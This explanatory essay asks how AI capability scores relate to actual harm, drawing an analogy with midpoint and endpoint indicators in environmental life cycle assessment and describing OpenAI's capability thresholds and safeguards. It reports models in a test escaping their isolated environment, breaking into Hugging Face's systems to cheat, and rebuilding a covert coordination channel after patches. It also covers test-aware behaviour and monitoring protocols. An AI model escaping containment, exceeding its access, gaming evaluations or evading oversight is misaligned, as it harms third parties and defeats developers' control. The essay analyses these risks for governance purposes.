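# Capability Metrics and Measures of Actual Harm in AI Risk Assessment

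## From what a model can do to the harm it causes

AI risk assessment is the practice of estimating what damage an AI system could do, how likely that damage is and what would reduce it. For severe risks, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, developers and regulators rely mostly on capability metrics, which score what a model can do on set tasks and serve as a proxy for the risk it poses. A developer can collect these scores before releasing a model. The aim is to avoid realized harm, meaning injury, loss or damage that has occurred and to which an AI system contributed, but several steps separate a model's capabilities from that harm. Environmental accounting has a similar difficulty with pollution. Its "midpoint" indicators measure something partway between emission and damage, and its "endpoint" indicators measure the damage itself.

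### The chain

For a general-purpose model, one that can write code, answer questions and operate software, the steps from development to harm run roughly like this:

1. Training inputs: the computing power, data and human work that go into making the model.
2. Capability: what the model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. Testers call that effort elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, extra tools, a larger computing budget or further training.
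3. Uplift or propensity. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they had without it. Propensity is how likely the model is to use a harmful ability, as distinct from having it.
4. Exposure: who can use the model, under what safeguards and at what scale.
5. A harmful event, such as a break-in, a fraud or the release of a pathogen.
6. Damage: the deaths, injuries and losses that follow from the event.

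A threat model is one path down this list, a step-by-step account of how a particular capability could lead to a particular harm.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses the safety engineering term "hazard" for a condition in which some property of a system has left its expected range, so that harm becomes possible. A model that has started to ignore the limits on its network access is a hazard even if it has not yet caused any harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over outcomes, usually per year.

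### One intrusion, link by link

Suppose a small criminal group wants to break into a hospital's network, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. The group has money, rented servers and a list of staff email addresses, but nobody who can write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system.

The developer can count the arithmetic operations used to train the model long before the group appears. California uses this count to decide which models its frontier AI law covers. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, puts the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The count is easy to state but far removed from what happens at the hospital. It has also become a less reliable guide to capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that developers increasingly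 improve models by letting them use more computing power while they work on an answer. California's count does not include that computing.

To measure capability, evaluators can set the model to work on a practice network and record how many flaws it finds, how many of its exploits run and how far it gets without help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new AI laws, says that the company's routine pre-release tests "measure proxies". OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. A high score would mean that the model can probably write the exploit the group lacks. It would not measure whether these particular criminals could get the model to write it and then use the result.

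Measuring uplift requires human participants. Researchers could give the model to some teams of modest skill and only the internet to others, then compare how often and how fast each team gets into a test network. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares the problem to a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and its height reflects how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. Each actor's money, expertise, materials or access already forms part of the ladder, and AI may add rungs. For the hospital group, the missing rung is the exploit. An intelligence service with its own exploit writers gains much less from the same model. Uplift therefore depends on both the model and the actor, so no score for the model alone can measure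 it for every actor.

In the hospital case a person supplies the intent, but when nobody does, the model's own propensity to misbehave matters. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test, meant only to measure their hacking ability, had escaped their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Musheno's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. Evaluators can estimate propensity by repeatedly placing a model in situations where misbehavior would give it an advantage and counting how often it misbehaves. These estimates are unreliable because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

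To assess exposure, the developer can count accounts, check how many harmful requests its safeguards stop, and note whether outsiders can download the model. Exposure also depends on how many hospitals run the flawed software and how quickly they patch it. The Hugging Face case shows that a model can create exposure without being publicly released. The models were being tested inside the company, but they could find a route to the internet.

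The next stage is the break-in itself. Hospitals and police can count intrusions, but the traces on a server may show that an exploit ran without showing who or what wrote it. AI companies see the requests to their models but usually not the victim. The damage has to be measured separately, in ransom paid, days of cancelled operations, and patients harmed because a record was missing. Two identical break-ins can cause very different amounts of damage if only one of the hospitals kept good backups.

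A leading indicator, such as a model's score on a practice network, changes before harm occurs, while a lagging indicator, such as a count of ransom payments, changes only afterward. Usage varies, though. In the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's rules for severe risks, the "lagging indicator" for self-improving AI is a sustained fivefold speed-up in producing a new generation of models. That speed-up would come after the ability arrives but before any injury.

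Leading indicators also help only if someone acts on them. According to one timeline that Musheno cites, weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI patched the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, and within days the models had rebuilt the channel they had used to coordinate.

### High scores without harm, harm without a threshold

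Recent cases give reason to doubt that higher capability scores go with greater harm. If they did, the steps between a model's capability and the harm it causes would matter little.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026, that the company's model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of OpenAI's two capability levels. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive the designation. OpenAI based it on evaluations rather than waiting for Astra to cause damage, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treats the Hugging Face incident as a separate development. By November, OpenAI had also placed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at the Critical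 level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Something similar happened earlier in biology. Bengio and colleagues recount that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. When no attack follows such a result, the test results alone cannot show whether the safeguards worked, the ability mattered less than the tests implied, nobody with bad intentions tried, or something else explains it.

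Harm also occurs where no capability threshold exists. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images is well documented, although systematic data on how common and serious it is remain limited. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model could become much better at impersonating a relative on the phone without coming near a threshold in any of these areas. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company decided to handle persuasion outside the framework, through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

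There is a decent argument for this. The effect of propaganda depends on its audience, so testing a model's writing before release may reveal little about that effect. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits such risks better, and says its other safety work covers harms below the framework's threshold. However, such monitoring detects misuse only after it has begun.

### What counts as severe

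Laws and company documents define severe harm by its outcomes, measured in casualties and dollars. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version of the New York law set the threshold at 100 people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* brought the threshold into line with California's, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the same wording from the final law.

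| Definition | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Severe harm", OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | None |
| "Catastrophic risk", SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss | A single incident, by one of three routes |
| "Systemic risk", OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion of property damage or loss | A single incident; given as an example of what the term includes |

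Under the two state laws, harm qualifies only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, the hospital gang's case falls outside all three routes. An intrusion that people direct and a model only helps with does not qualify, even if it does $2 billion of damage. The Hugging Face intrusion looks much closer to the listed routes, since the models left their test environment and attacked on their own, but nothing in Musheno's account suggests losses anywhere near $1 billion. The single-incident condition also excludes harm that accumulates slowly, so a million separate frauds of $2,000 each would not qualify, though they would cost victims $2 billion in total.

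These definitions identify the harms the laws aim to prevent, but developers' duties under the laws begin before any harm occurs. SB 53 uses training computation to determine which models it covers, and requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Deaths and dollar losses enter that judgment only through the definition of the catastrophe. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", and three of the four kinds require that death, injury or other harm has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

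OpenAI's two safety documents show how loosely capability thresholds are tied to amounts of harm. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain its compliance with the new laws, sets a threshold for financial damage at least a hundred times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. Yet its upper tiers for cyber and biological capability repeat the older thresholds almost word for word. A model that can help a novice make a known biological threat reaches the second tier in the newer document and "High" in the older one, even though the harm considered is 50 deaths in the first and thousands in the second. This may be defensible, since the same ability could lead to an attack of either size, but it means that nobody derived the thresholds from a quantity of harm. The older document may soon change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI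 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

### The three-layer proposal of 2023

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) predates most of these rules. It called capability testing "critical, but insufficient" and proposed evaluation at three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

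Weidinger and colleagues used misinformation as their example. A capability test can show how often a model produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who is using the system, for what, and whether the application labels its output clearly, so evaluators have to study people using it. Effects on public knowledge or trust in the media also depend on institutions such as fact-checkers, and evaluators can look for these effects only at the scale of a society. Work on the three layers can go on at once rather than in sequence, and people also influence the model, for instance when the opinions of those who label training data shape what it does. The systemic layer also includes a gradual loss of trust that no single event causes, which the six-link chain handles badly.

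The proposal departed from common practice in the field. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 papers on the ethics of AI systems, which focus more on fairness and privacy than on catastrophe. Of these measures, 57% assessed the model, 43% assessed its output, and 25% assessed the interaction between user and output. Some measures fell into more than one category. They stopped collecting papers in February 2024, so the figures describe practice around the time of the proposal and don't measure its effect.

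Uptake since then looks partial. Rismani and colleagues cite the 2023 paper in their own argument for evaluating whole systems. For severe risks, the closest thing to the human-interaction layer is a trial that compares people with and without a model. Musheno mentions one with 153 participants doing laboratory work, and wants the US government to coordinate tests that make the same comparison for novices, experts, organizations and states. It is hard to say how much Weidinger and colleagues influenced any of this. Uptake is weakest at the systemic layer. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation among its systemic risks but gives it no capability tiers, and the company describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of critical safety incidents every year, starting in 2027.

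## Midpoint and endpoint indicators in life cycle impact assessment

Environmental scientists faced a gap between what they could measure and what people cared about long before AI developers did. A factory can measure how much sulfur dioxide it emits, but nobody can trace that gas to a particular death. Life cycle impact assessment estimates the damage from such emissions. It is one phase of life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from the extraction of its raw materials to its disposal.

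The work starts with an inventory, a list of everything the product's life cycle releases and uses up. The international standard then requires three steps, according to *Evaluation of Environmental Impacts in Life Cycle Assessment* (2003), a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) report on two of its expert workshops. Analysts choose impact categories, such as climate change, with an indicator and a model for each. They sort the inventory into those categories, and then they calculate a result for each one. The standard also lets them weight the categories against one another to get a single score.

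### Two loads of bricks

ReCiPe, a Dutch method common in Europe, calculates both midpoints and endpoints. *ReCiPe2016* (Huijbregts, Steinmann and colleagues, 2016) describes its second version, and *ReCiPe 2016 v1.1* (Huijbregts, Steinmann and colleagues, 2017) gives the factors used below. The emissions in the example are invented.

Suppose a builder needs a load of 1,000 bricks and can buy it from either of two kilns. Kiln A burns natural gas. For each load, it emits 900 kg of carbon dioxide, 2 kg of methane from leaking pipes and 0.1 kg of fine particles (less than 2.5 micrometers across). Kiln B burns wood waste and a little coal, and emits 600 kg of carbon dioxide, 0.5 kg of fine particles and 1 kg of sulfur dioxide. A real inventory would list many more substances and also cover digging the clay and driving the bricks to the site.

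Carbon dioxide and methane go into the climate change category. The particles go into a separate category for particulate matter, along with the sulfur dioxide, which forms particles in the air. Sulfur dioxide also acidifies soil, but in ReCiPe that counts as damage to plants, and the builder is asking only about harm to people.

To get a midpoint value, the analyst converts each substance in a category into an equivalent amount of one reference substance. For climate change, the reference is carbon dioxide and the indicator is global warming potential. This is the extra heat that a kilogram of a gas traps over a set period, divided by the extra heat that a kilogram of carbon dioxide traps over that period. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but leaves the air much sooner, so its global warming potential is much lower over longer periods. A kilogram of fossil methane counts as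 85 kg of carbon dioxide over 20 years, 36 kg over 100 years and 4.9 kg over 1,000 years.

For particles, the midpoint is the amount people inhale. Averaged worldwide, a kilogram of sulfur dioxide leads people to inhale 0.29 times as much particulate matter as a kilogram of particles emitted directly from the chimney. Over 100 years, kiln A scores 972 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent (900 + 2 × 36) and kiln B 600 kg. On particles, kiln A scores 0.1 kg and kiln B 0.79 kg.

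Kiln A is worse for the climate and kiln B is worse for the air, so the builder needs a common unit. For human health, ReCiPe uses the disability-adjusted life year, which counts years lost to early death together with years that people live with a disability. The conversion is a single multiplication:

endpoint damage = midpoint value × conversion factor

Huijbregts and colleagues (2016) use one factor per category for each type of damage because they treat everything after the midpoint as identical for all substances in the category. For example, a given amount of warming has the same effect on malaria whether methane or carbon dioxide caused it. The health factor for climate change covers malnutrition, malaria, diarrhea and floods, and the one for particles covers deaths from lung cancer and from heart and lung diseases.

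Some choices behind these factors are matters of judgment, so ReCiPe comes with three sets of them. The "individualist" set has a 20-year horizon, includes only undisputed effects and is based on the assumption that people will adapt well. The "hierarchist" set has a 100-year horizon and follows scientific consensus. The "egalitarian" set has the longest horizon and includes every effect for which data exist. ReCiPe's developers encourage analysts to run all three as a check on their results.

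| | Individualist | Hierarchist | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Midpoint values** | | | |
| Climate, kiln A (kg CO2 equivalent) | 1,070 | 972 | 910 |
| Climate, kiln B (kg CO2 equivalent) | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Particles, kiln A (kg) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Particles, kiln B (kg) | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| **Conversion factors (healthy life lost)** | | | |
| Per kg CO2 equivalent | 8.12 × 10⁻⁸ years (2.6 seconds) | 9.28 × 10⁻⁷ years (29 seconds) | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ years (6.6 minutes) |
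| Per kg of particles | 6.29 × 10⁻⁴ years (5.5 hours) | 6.29 × 10⁻⁴ years (5.5 hours) | 6.29 × 10⁻⁴ years (5.5 hours) |
| **Endpoint values (hours of healthy life lost)** | | | |
| Kiln A, climate and particles | 1.3 | 8.5 | 100.2 |
| Kiln B, climate and particles | 3.2 | 9.2 | 70.1 |

The builder should choose kiln A under the first two sets of factors and kiln B under the egalitarian set. The hierarchist result is close to a tie, and a climate factor about 26% higher would reverse it. Most of the difference between the results comes from the climate factor, which is 154 times as large in the egalitarian set as in the individualist one. The egalitarian set's longer time horizon accounts for a factor of about 47, because carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries. Assumptions about disease and how well people will cope account for the remaining factor of 3.3.

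A builder who cared only about climate change could ignore all of this. Both kilns' climate scores go through the same conversion factor, so the factor cancels:

(972 × F) / (600 × F) = 972 / 600 = 1.62

Kiln A does 62% more climate damage than kiln B whatever the value of F. A tenfold error in F would change the number of lost hours but not the order of the kilns. Within one impact category, then, the midpoint is enough to choose between two products. Calculating it still requires someone to choose a time horizon, and a kiln that leaked much more methane than its rival could look better or worse depending on that choice.

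The factors that convert midpoint scores into harm do not cancel in a comparison between categories. Kiln A emits 372 kg more carbon dioxide equivalent and kiln B emits 0.69 kg more particles, so the builder has to know how much carbon dioxide does as much harm as a kilogram of particles, which the midpoint scores do not show. The amount is about 7,700 kg with the individualist factors, 680 kg with the hierarchist ones and 50 kg with the egalitarian ones.

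The cancellation also depends on the category having a single conversion factor, and ReCiPe's fossil fuel category doesn't have one. Its midpoint indicator is energy content, and its endpoint indicator is the extra cost of extracting fuel in the future. In the 2017 report, Huijbregts and colleagues put that cost at $0.46 for a kilogram of crude oil and $0.03 for a kilogram of hard coal. Coal holds less energy per kilogram than oil, but the difference is far smaller than fifteenfold. Two products with the same midpoint score could therefore lead to very different extraction costs, depending on which fuel they use.

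ReCiPe still leaves three kinds of damage in three units: healthy years lost for people, species lost over time for ecosystems, and dollars for resources. Combining them requires weights, which people have to supply. Patrick Hofstetter, then a researcher at the US Environmental Protection Agency, warned that people asked to divide 100 points among a list of categories tend to start from an equal split and adjust from there. Seventeen midpoint categories would start at about 6 points each and three kinds of damage at about 33, so whoever draws up the list influences the weights.

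### The Brighton debate

Hofstetter gave that warning in May 2000 at a workshop in Brighton, England, where about 50 experts discussed whether impact assessment should stop at midpoints or continue to endpoints. Bare, Hofstetter and colleagues recorded the arguments in *Life Cycle Impact Assessment Workshop Summary*. At the time, the two approaches belonged to rival methods, and an analyst usually picked one.

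Mark Goedkoop, a consultant who had helped develop an endpoint method, argued for endpoints on practical grounds: many people in companies, especially decision-makers, can't relate to something as abstract as an ozone depletion potential. Goedkoop also argued that weighting is hard enough for panel members without asking them to work out the damage themselves. Endpoints also put climate change and ozone depletion into the same unit, so part of the comparison can be based on science rather than a panel's judgment.

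Defenders of midpoints replied that the data and models were too weak for this. Tom McKone of the University of California, Berkeley, described the choice as one between the greater relevance of endpoints and the greater reliability of midpoints. He noted that human cancer data existed for fewer than 30 chemicals and animal test data for only about 200, so endpoint figures for all other chemicals rested on highly uncertain estimates. Midpoints are also easier to check. With acid rain, for example, scientists can measure a lake's acidity much more easily than they can count the species the acid has harmed.

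José Potting of the Technical University of Denmark compared several indicators for acidification, each closer to the final damage than the last. The closer the indicator was to the damage, the more the location of the emission mattered, and the uncertainty from ignoring location grew by orders of magnitude. This is a strong argument against using a single worldwide endpoint figure for a pollutant whose effects are local. The argument is much weaker for carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere.

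Edgar Hertwich of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology raised a subtler problem, which the two kilns illustrate. Suppose the hierarchist climate factor could be three times too high or three times too low. Kiln A's climate damage would then lie anywhere from 2.6 to 23.7 hours, and kiln B's from 1.6 to 14.6 hours. The two ranges overlap heavily, so a reader would conclude that nobody can say which kiln is worse for the climate. Yet kiln A is 62% worse at every value of the factor, because any error in the factor affects both kilns equally. Hertwich called this compounding uncertainty, and recommended taking the difference between products early, in the inventory and again at the midpoint, before adding the uncertain later steps.

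Another argument for midpoints was that they can cover damage nobody has modelled. Jane Bare of the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the example of ozone depletion, which can harm crops, marine life, building materials and people's immune systems. A midpoint that measures ozone loss covers all of these harms in principle, while the endpoint methods popular at the time left them out. ReCiPe's 2016 version still converts ozone depletion only into skin cancer and, in the egalitarian set, cataracts.

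Hofstetter disagreed that this made midpoints more complete in any useful sense, and preferred to track the gaps in a separate precautionary index. His objection has some merit, because a midpoint's broader coverage helps only readers who know which effects it includes. For example, a midpoint score covers crop damage only if the reader knows that ozone loss damages crops. Bare and colleagues noted that people on weighting panels may not know all the effects behind a category, whether it is a midpoint or an endpoint.

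By the end of the workshop, the experts agreed that midpoint and endpoint indicators were both useful and that analysts should have both within one consistent framework. No existing model could provide this, and the experts did not settle what form the framework should take.

### Keeping both levels

Soon afterward, Hertwich and Hammitt's *A decision-analytic framework for impact assessment part I* described impact assessment as a form of decision analysis. It distinguished ends, which people value for their own sake, from means, which matter because of what they lead to. Healthy lives are an end, and an intact ozone layer is mostly a means. A midpoint indicator is a constructed scale for a means. Part II argued for keeping midpoints because they are better for comparing similar impacts when the effects on the ends are very uncertain.

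The second part also sets a test for indicators, which should include a fact only if it is relevant and good enough information about it exists for everything being compared. Otherwise a chemical could look worse than its substitute just because toxicologists had studied it more. On this view, endpoint evidence should inform people's judgments about how much each category matters, and midpoints should be used for comparisons within a category. The kiln example fits this division, since the conversion factor didn't help compare climate scores but was needed to weigh climate against particles.

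An international group took up the Brighton proposal in a joint project of UNEP and SETAC, a professional society for environmental toxicologists and chemists. *The LCIA Midpoint-damage Framework of the UNEP/SETAC Life Cycle Initiative* (Jolliet, Müller-Wenk and colleagues, 2004) maps the links from emissions through midpoints to damage. Solid arrows mark links that have a quantitative model, and dashed arrows mark links that scientists know only roughly or can only describe in words. Where an arrow is dashed, the assessment gives numbers only up to the midpoint and adds a written description of the likely damage.

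Jolliet and colleagues also said that scientists describing a pathway should state, for each link, how much extra output results from one extra unit of input, given the background conditions. They should also report the uncertainties, the time lags, the area affected and any checks against measured data. Even with this information, the group warned, a damage indicator is "always a simplified model of a very complex reality".

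Simple indicators can also catch mistakes in elaborate ones. Pennington's *Current Issues in the Characterisation of Toxicological Impacts* describes a case in which a detailed endpoint model gave some chemicals misleadingly low scores because it left out the route by which pollutants in sediment enter the aquatic food web. Analysts spotted the error only because the scores did not fit crude measures of how long the chemicals last, how much they build up in living things and how poisonous they are.

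### Are capability scores midpoints?

None of these researchers was writing about AI, so the comparison has to be judged on its own merits. A capability score has much in common with a midpoint indicator. It measures something partway along a causal chain that ends in damage, and evaluators can repeat the measurement. Like a midpoint, it also covers many possible harms. A model that gets better at writing exploits becomes more dangerous to hospitals, water companies and targets that no threat model mentions.

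The cancellation argument carries over to one common situation in AI, where it is a fair defense of using capability tests to compare successive versions of a product. Suppose a developer replaces a model with one that scores higher on exploit writing, and offers it to the same users behind the same safeguards. The number of hospitals running vulnerable software and the harm from a day of cancelled operations are the same for both models. The developer can therefore conclude, without knowing either, that the newer model probably adds to the expected harm from intrusions.

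Ranking models by test score stops being a reliable guide to harm when the steps between capability and harm differ from one model to another. A weaker model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards may do more damage than a stronger one available only through accounts that are checked.

Even with identical safeguards, a test score is harder to convert into harm than a kilogram of carbon dioxide. A constant factor works for carbon dioxide because, at least for amounts this small, two hundred kilograms cause twice the warming of one hundred. But a model that solves 40% of a set of hacking problems is not twice as dangerous as one that solves 20%. For the hospital gang that lacks only an exploit, the rise from 20% to 30% may change nothing, and the rise from 30% to 40% may supply the exploit. A conversion from score to harm would have to allow for such jumps, which would come at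 different scores for different attackers.

Toxicity may be a better comparison than climate change. ReCiPe usually places a midpoint where the mechanism becomes the same for everything in the category. Pennington observed that toxic chemicals have no such point, because they differ in how they spread, how people are exposed to them and what they do in the body. Existing toxicity factors therefore have to model the whole chain. AI capabilities seem similar. The path from a model's help to actual harm involves different people, materials and defenses for a pathogen than for an exploit, and even two exploits may have little in common after the model writes them.

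The largest difference is in how long a conversion factor stays valid. Physical factors do change. The 2017 corrections to ReCiPe added particles from sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia to the hierarchist set in full, updated some population figures and fixed an error in a toxicity model. Some factors also depend on speculative assumptions about society. The radiation factor, for example, assumes a world population of 10 billion for the next 100,000 years. But these revisions mostly reflect better knowledge of a physical process that stays roughly the same while scientists study it, whereas people who misuse AI can change their methods when a safeguard blocks them.

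The factor that converts a model's capability score into expected harm depends on how attackers and defenders behave. If hospitals install a patch within two days instead of thirty, an exploit for that flaw works for a fifteenth as long, but the score of the model that wrote it doesn't change. A developer can change the factor overnight by tightening or loosening access to the model. The factor can even change sign, since a hospital's own staff could use the same ability to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Pollutants can also have opposite effects. At Brighton, Wolfram Krewitt of the University of Stuttgart showed that nitrogen oxide emissions can either add to or reduce the health damage from ozone. But researchers can model the chemistry that determines which effect occurs, whereas the effect of an AI capability depends on whether attackers or defenders use it first.

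There is also much less evidence from which to estimate a factor for AI. Scientists based the factor for particles on studies of illness and death in large populations. For radiation they used data on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and on workers exposed on the job, and they still disagree about how to extrapolate from those doses to the much lower ones that matter for most products. The three ReCiPe sets divide the high-dose risk by 2, 6 or 10 to estimate the risk at low doses. There is no comparable record of catastrophes caused with AI, so any factor for them has to come from risk models and expert judgment.

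Without such figures, a developer cannot use capability scores to settle trade-offs between categories, such as whether to spend its next month on biological or cyber safeguards, however accurate the scores are. The definitions of severe harm do contain something like exchange rates. Dividing the dollar thresholds by the casualty thresholds gives about $20 million per casualty in California's law and something like $100 million in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Neither California nor OpenAI presented these ratios as weights, and they compare kinds of damage rather than kinds of capability, so they would help only after someone had converted the scores into casualties and dollars.

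The 2004 framework is easier to adapt to AI than ReCiPe's numbers. A developer could use its solid and dashed arrows to draw the path from a hacking score to harmed patients, though most arrows after the capability test would be dashed. The developer could also state the background conditions for each link, such as who can use the model and how quickly hospitals patch their systems. These entries would need dates, because most hospitals may have patched a flaw by the summer that was still open in the spring.

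## How capability tests trigger safeguards

AI developers cannot reliably convert test scores into expected harm, so for severe risks they base decisions on capability itself. A developer sets a capability threshold in advance, the level at which a model needs stronger protection, and then tests new models against it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good main example because OpenAI has now taken models to its highest level.

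### From threat model to decision

OpenAI's process starts with threat models. In cybersecurity, for example, the company worries that a model could automate much of the work of an attack and so make attacks far more numerous. OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, including that tests can measure the capability behind it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff from across the company, approves the threat models.

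Each tracked category has two thresholds. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers abilities that open a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets". It is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

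Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed beforehand that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. If the company had set the mark for a batch of hacking problems at 60%, a score of 45% would let the Safety Advisory Group conclude that the model is below the threshold, and a score of 65% would call for a closer look. (These percentages are invented.)

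The closer look, called a "deep dive", can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organizations. The advisory group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It considers the quality of the tests as well as the scores, so the decision doesn't follow automatically from any score.

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, OpenAI assesses whether its safeguards are good enough. Staff write a report listing the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The procedure therefore takes the likelihood of harm into account only after the model has crossed a threshold. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board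 committee oversees the decision.

The second half of this procedure, the safeguards, is looser than the first. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mostly favorable critique of the document's structure, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that they work, and so don't commit it to much. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't quantify what is sufficient.

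### What has changed since April 2025

Version 2 of the framework, dated April 15, 2025, still seems to be in force. OpenAI called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026, and its September 1 announcement about Astra still linked to it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a planned rewrite in August, but the new version does not seem to have appeared yet.

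OpenAI has changed its practice more than the text. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it isolated the computers that run model-written code more strictly and extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards by stage, from containment during research to protection against misuse after release.

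Version 2's only instruction for a model with Critical cyber ability was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But it declared Astra Critical on September 1 and released it on September 3, apparently with no new version in place. The closest thing to a published Critical standard is in the September 1 announcement, where OpenAI says safeguards must stop malicious users from obtaining new exploits or complete attacks, and must quickly detect and contain a model that acts without authorization.

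Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads "halt". It paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until August 28, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI accepted these delays before any known harm from Astra. While preparing Astra for release, OpenAI also wrote the standard that Astra had to meet.

### Warning levels

A threshold is of little use if a developer still needs three months to build the safeguards after finding that a model has crossed it. Developers therefore look for precursor capabilities, which a model would probably show before it could do the dangerous thing. Before a model can take over a whole company network, for example, it must be able to complete the separate steps. Developers can also set an early-warning level, a score below the dangerous one at which they start preparing.

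How far below depends on the pace of progress. If scores rise by *r* points a month, safeguards take *m* months to build and the developer tests every *t* months, then:

warning level = dangerous level − *r* × (*m* + *t*)

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on one OpenAI hacking exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, or about 16 points a month. If 80% were the dangerous level, safeguards took two months and tests were monthly, the warning level would be about 31%, barely above GPT-5's score. This is only a rough guide, because scores don't rise in straight lines, but at such a pace almost any new model would set off the warning. OpenAI likewise said in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

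On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in the Astra model. Because of that doubt, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It made a firm determination 25 days after the announcement.

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" for its tests below the critical level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

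### Other developers and the European code

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic helped to found. It says every member has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The triggers in these frameworks differ, though.

OpenAI and Anthropic have used similar capability thresholds for biology. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help to novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced, set its threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That version had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic was still studying.

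The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for cyber and biological risks. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition of the biological level uses the same phrase.

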